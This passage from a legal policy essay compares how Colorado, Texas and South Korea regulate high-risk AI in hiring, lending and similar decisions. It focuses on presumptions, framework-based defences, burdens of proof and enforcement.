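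NIST, like ISO/IEC 42001, still leaves the organisation to decide how much risk is acceptable. Suppose the employer decided to keep its tool as long as applicants over 50 advanced at no less than 60% of the rate for younger ones, and then measured 65%. The attorney general would say that the limit was far too low, but would have to show this with evidence from outside the framework, such as the federal four-fifths rule or the limits other employers use.

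The presumption required a "reasonable" programme, so the attorney general could challenge the 60% limit directly. The defence required compliance with the framework, and a 60% limit is compatible with that. But the defence also required the employer to have cured the violation, and an employer that considers 65% acceptable has presumably changed nothing.

An Ohio cybersecurity law offers some precedent. Since 2018, it has given companies a defence to certain claims over data breaches if their security programme "reasonably conforms" to a recognised framework, such as one by NIST. That phrase is more forgiving than Colorado's "in compliance with", and it suits a document made up of recommendations. The Ohio law appears to have produced little case law, so Colorado's courts would have had few decisions to draw on.

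Colorado's act also referred to the "latest version" of the NIST framework. This would have kept the defence up to date without new legislation, but it gave a federal agency some control over a state law. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called on NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. Such a revision could have made the framework less useful for preventing discrimination, which was the act's purpose.

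### What Colorado requires from 2027

Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk management programme and the impact assessment. It covers technology that "materially influences" a decision about someone's access to such things as work, credit, housing or health care. The new duties are mostly about information:

- Developers must give deployers a description of the intended uses, the categories of training data, the known limitations, and how to monitor the system.
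- Deployers must tell people about the technology before using it in a decision about them.
- After an adverse decision, deployers have 30 days to explain in plain language what role the technology played.
- The person can then correct wrong data and ask for "meaningful human review", which the deployer must provide if it is commercially reasonable.
- Both must keep records for at least three years.

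Most of this is much easier to prove than reasonable care. A lender can produce the notice it sent and show when it sent it. Human review is the exception, because the reviewer must consider the primary evidence and must not "default to the system output". Written reasons that refer to the applicant's own documents would help to prove that the reviewer met both requirements.

Proving all this does not show that a lender's model is fair, and compliance with the new law is no defence under any other law. In a discrimination case, the court will divide the fault between developer and deployer. Neither can use a contract to pass the cost of its own discrimination to the other, except that a developer that has met its documentation duties may still protect itself against uses it never intended.

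Before suing, the attorney general must normally give a company 60 days to correct a violation if a correction is possible. This requirement doesn't apply to knowing or repeated violations, and it ends in 2030. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The legislature gave the attorney general's office $46,190 for the first year, assuming the law would require an additional 0.4 of a full-time post. With so little staff time, the office will probably depend on complaints, as New York City did. From January 2028, it must report each year how many lawsuits it has filed and how many companies failed to correct a violation in time.

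The attorney general must also adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027, the day the duties begin. An interim draft appeared on 6 October. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The attorney general's office had promised only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Crenshaw objected that the promise is not binding and does not define those words. EPIC, a privacy organisation, and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules.

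The draft contains its own presumption about when a system materially influences a decision. The Chamber wants this presumption narrowed. It appears to work against companies, since a business that uses a score would have to explain why the score did not matter. In New York City, by contrast, an employer can decide privately that the law does not cover its tool.

### Texas and the proof of intent

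The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* took effect on 1 January 2026 and includes a defence based on a NIST document. It has no category of high-risk systems like Colorado's, although an earlier bill, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 1709*, did. The Act mainly prohibits certain deliberate acts, such as developing or deploying AI with the intent to encourage suicide or to discriminate unlawfully. An unequal outcome is "not sufficient by itself" to show an intent to discriminate, so the state could not win a case merely by showing that a hiring tool selects women at half the rate of men.

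This leaves companies with far less to prove, since they do not have to test their systems, write an impact assessment or adopt a framework. Insurers are exempt from the discrimination rule if insurance law already covers discrimination, and federally insured banks satisfy the rule by complying with banking law.

The act also establishes a rebuttable presumption that a company "used reasonable care as required under this chapter". Every defendant in Texas gets this presumption, whereas companies in Colorado had to qualify for it. Its purpose is unclear, because the chapter's prohibitions don't mention reasonable care and depend instead on intent, which the state has to prove anyway. The legislature may have kept the wording from an earlier draft that imposed a duty of care on companies.

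The framework defence is just as awkward. A court may not hold a company liable if it discovers the violation through any of these:

- feedback from someone who believes that a violation has occurred
- testing, including adversarial testing
- following guidelines set by state agencies
- an internal review, if the company substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework

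The framework therefore matters only to companies that rely on an internal review, because a company that finds the same problem through testing does not need it. Since many internal reviews include some testing, a defendant with a weak risk management programme would naturally say that it found the problem through testing.

NIST published the Generative AI Profile in July 2024 as a companion to its main framework. It covers risks such as invented facts and harmful bias in systems that produce text, images and other content. It is a poor fit for an ordinary credit-scoring model, and the model's owner would do better to rely on the main framework as "another" recognised one. Texas's "substantially complies" test is more realistic than Colorado's because minor omissions would not rule out the defence.

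Unlike Colorado's 2024 act, the Texas defence does not mention curing the violation. Read literally, it would let a company discover a violation, leave it in place and still escape liability. A court would probably resist that result, but it would have to find a requirement to cure elsewhere in the act. It is also strange for a company to discover its own intent, so the defence makes most sense where the wrongdoer is one person, as when a lender's review finds that an analyst secretly adjusted a model to reject applicants of a particular religion.

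The attorney general can investigate a company after receiving a complaint through an official website. The company may have to describe its system's purpose, data and outputs in general terms, and disclose any performance metrics it uses, the system's known limitations and its monitoring arrangements. The act does not penalise a company for using no metrics. After a notice of violation, the company has 60 days to correct the problem, document the correction and change its policies. The penalty for a violation that cannot be corrected is $80,000 to $200,000.

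No lawsuit under the act seems to have become public by early December 2026. Texas has sued technology companies this year, but under older laws. Crowell & Moring's *Texas Targets Big Tech With Wave of Suits and Investigations* describes an 11 May lawsuit accusing Netflix of deceptive trade practices. Attorney General Ken Paxton sued OpenAI on 23 October, and *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (Smalley, 2026) reports that this case also relies on the deceptive trade practices laws. A deception claim depends largely on what a company told its customers, which is much easier to document than an intent to discriminate.

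Paxton also asked for a remedy that goes far beyond the AI act. Klibanoff (2026) reports in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* that OpenAI would need approval from a court-appointed evaluator for new models. If the court agreed, Texas would be imposing third-party assessment on one company, even though it has no general testing requirement for AI.

Enforcement in Texas may change in 2027. Law360's *Democrat Nathan Johnson Wins Race For Texas AG* reports that Johnson was elected attorney general, and its *Attys Consider Corporate Implications Of Blue Texas* reports that the state's incoming leaders have promised more consumer protection. Johnson will have exclusive authority to bring cases under the act but will still have to prove intent.

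### South Korea's route through the ministry

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to "high-impact" AI, defined as systems that may significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in listed areas. These areas include health care, energy, transport, hiring, loan screening and the assessment of schoolchildren. The list resembles Annex III of the EU's AI Act, but a system in a listed area is high-impact only if its effect is also significant.

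In South Korea, a company must check in advance whether its system is high-impact. It can decide for itself using guidelines from the Ministry of Science and ICT, or ask the ministry to confirm, and the ministry may consult a committee of experts. This is an advantage over the European and American laws, because a small company can get an official answer before it spends money on compliance. The company still has to describe the system honestly, and the answer may no longer hold if the company changes the system's purpose.

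The ministry has interpreted the high-impact category narrowly. When the law took effect, officials said that a system may fall outside the category if a person makes the final decision. They gave driverless cars as practically the only current example of a high-impact system. A bank whose staff approve every loan could therefore conclude that its scoring model is not high-impact, even if the staff almost always follow the score. The same model would be high-risk under the EU's draft guidelines.

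Companies with high-impact systems have five main duties:

- They run a risk management plan.
- They prepare to explain the system's results, its main criteria and its training data, as far as this is technically possible.
- They adopt measures to protect users.
- They put people in charge of supervising the system.
- They keep documents that show what they have done.

The presidential decree that implements the act requires companies, among other things, to publish the main points of their measures and keep the supporting documents for five years. The ministry's guidelines give practical advice on each duty. The ministry can recommend that companies follow its detailed measures, but it cannot fine them just for choosing another method. A company that has already taken equivalent measures under another law, such as the rules for medical devices, does not have to repeat them.

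Outside assessment is voluntary. The act requires companies to "endeavour" to assess the impact of high-impact AI on basic rights and to have it verified and certified before they offer it. Public bodies must give preference to certified products when they use high-impact AI, so a company that sells to schools or government agencies has a commercial reason to apply. The Telecommunications Technology Association, a Korean standards and testing body, already offered a certificate for trustworthy AI before the act took effect. Under the act, certification doesn't create a presumption that a company has met the five duties.

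The ministry can fine a company for neglecting its risk management only if the company disobeys an order to correct the problem, and it must investigate before issuing that order. The maximum fine is low, at 30 million won (about $20,000). The ministry also announced a grace period of at least a year for fines, during which it would investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious violations of rights. It opened a help desk for companies' questions. Until the grace period ends, companies can learn from the ministry's advice but hardly at all from penalties or court decisions.

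Some critics thought the law protected the wrong people. Minbyun, an association of human rights lawyers, and other groups pointed out that the "users" in the act are often hospitals, banks and public institutions. A patient or loan applicant is merely someone affected by the system. The National Human Rights Commission also criticised the decree for failing to define high-impact AI clearly. The ministry's emphasis on final human decisions strengthens the critics' case, since a person who signs off on a hundred rejections a day provides little protection.

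### Who has to prove what

The difference between a presumption and a defence matters most when the evidence is evenly balanced. Suppose two competent experts disagree about whether an employer's risk programme was good enough, and the judge finds them equally convincing. The employer would have won under Colorado's presumption, because the attorney general had to show a lack of care, but would have lost under Colorado's defence, because the employer had to prove its own compliance.

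| Device | What the company shows | What the authority shows |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's presumption (repealed) | That it carried out its specific duties, including a reasonable risk programme | That it was careless anyway |
| Colorado's defence (repealed) | That it found and cured the violation, and complied with a framework | That the violation occurred |
| Texas's presumption | Nothing | A prohibited act, including the required intent |
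| Texas's defence | That it discovered the violation in one of the listed ways | That the violation occurred |
| Korean guidelines | What it did to meet its duties, if the ministry investigates | Grounds for a corrective order, then disobedience |

The Texas act does not expressly assign the burden of proving its defence. A defendant that relies on its own internal review would normally have to produce the evidence, because only the defendant has it. In Korea, a company that followed the guidelines would have a strong argument against an order, but a court could still disagree with the ministry's reading of the act.

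These mechanisms all work somewhat differently from the European presumption for harmonised standards, which are written to support particular articles of the AI Act. NIST wrote its framework for voluntary use by almost any organisation, before Colorado or Texas had passed its law, so the framework unsurprisingly does not cover the questions a judge would ask.

Supporters of framework defences can point out that legislators are badly placed to write technical rules, and that a company operating in many states can run one programme for all of them. Crenshaw makes a similar request, saying the Chamber wants Colorado's new rules to be compatible with existing compliance systems. A defence that depends on discovering faults also gives companies a reason to look for them. Without such a defence, a cautious lawyer may advise a client not to test for discrimination, because the results could become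 evidence against the client.

Colorado lawmakers replaced the act despite these benefits. CBS News' *Colorado lawmakers pass new AI Act after years-long battle* quotes the state senate's minority leader, Lisa Frizell, who said that the original act would have a "chilling effect" on attracting technology businesses. Companies had to carry out all of its duties to benefit from the presumption, and even then they could not be sure that a court would accept their programme. The new act gave businesses a shorter list of duties in place of this uncertain protection, which is a reasonable trade from their point of view.

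People affected by the systems lost more, because the 2024 act required deployers to check for discrimination every year and report what they found. From January 2027, a rejected applicant in Colorado will get an explanation and may have the decision reviewed, but the new law does not require anyone to check whether the system rejects too many people like them. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) describes the 2024 act as the first law of its kind in the United States. A better compromise might have kept the yearly check and the defence for companies that correct what they find, and had the attorney general specify which NIST outcomes a hiring or lending system must meet. The 2024 act gave the attorney general the power to write such rules.
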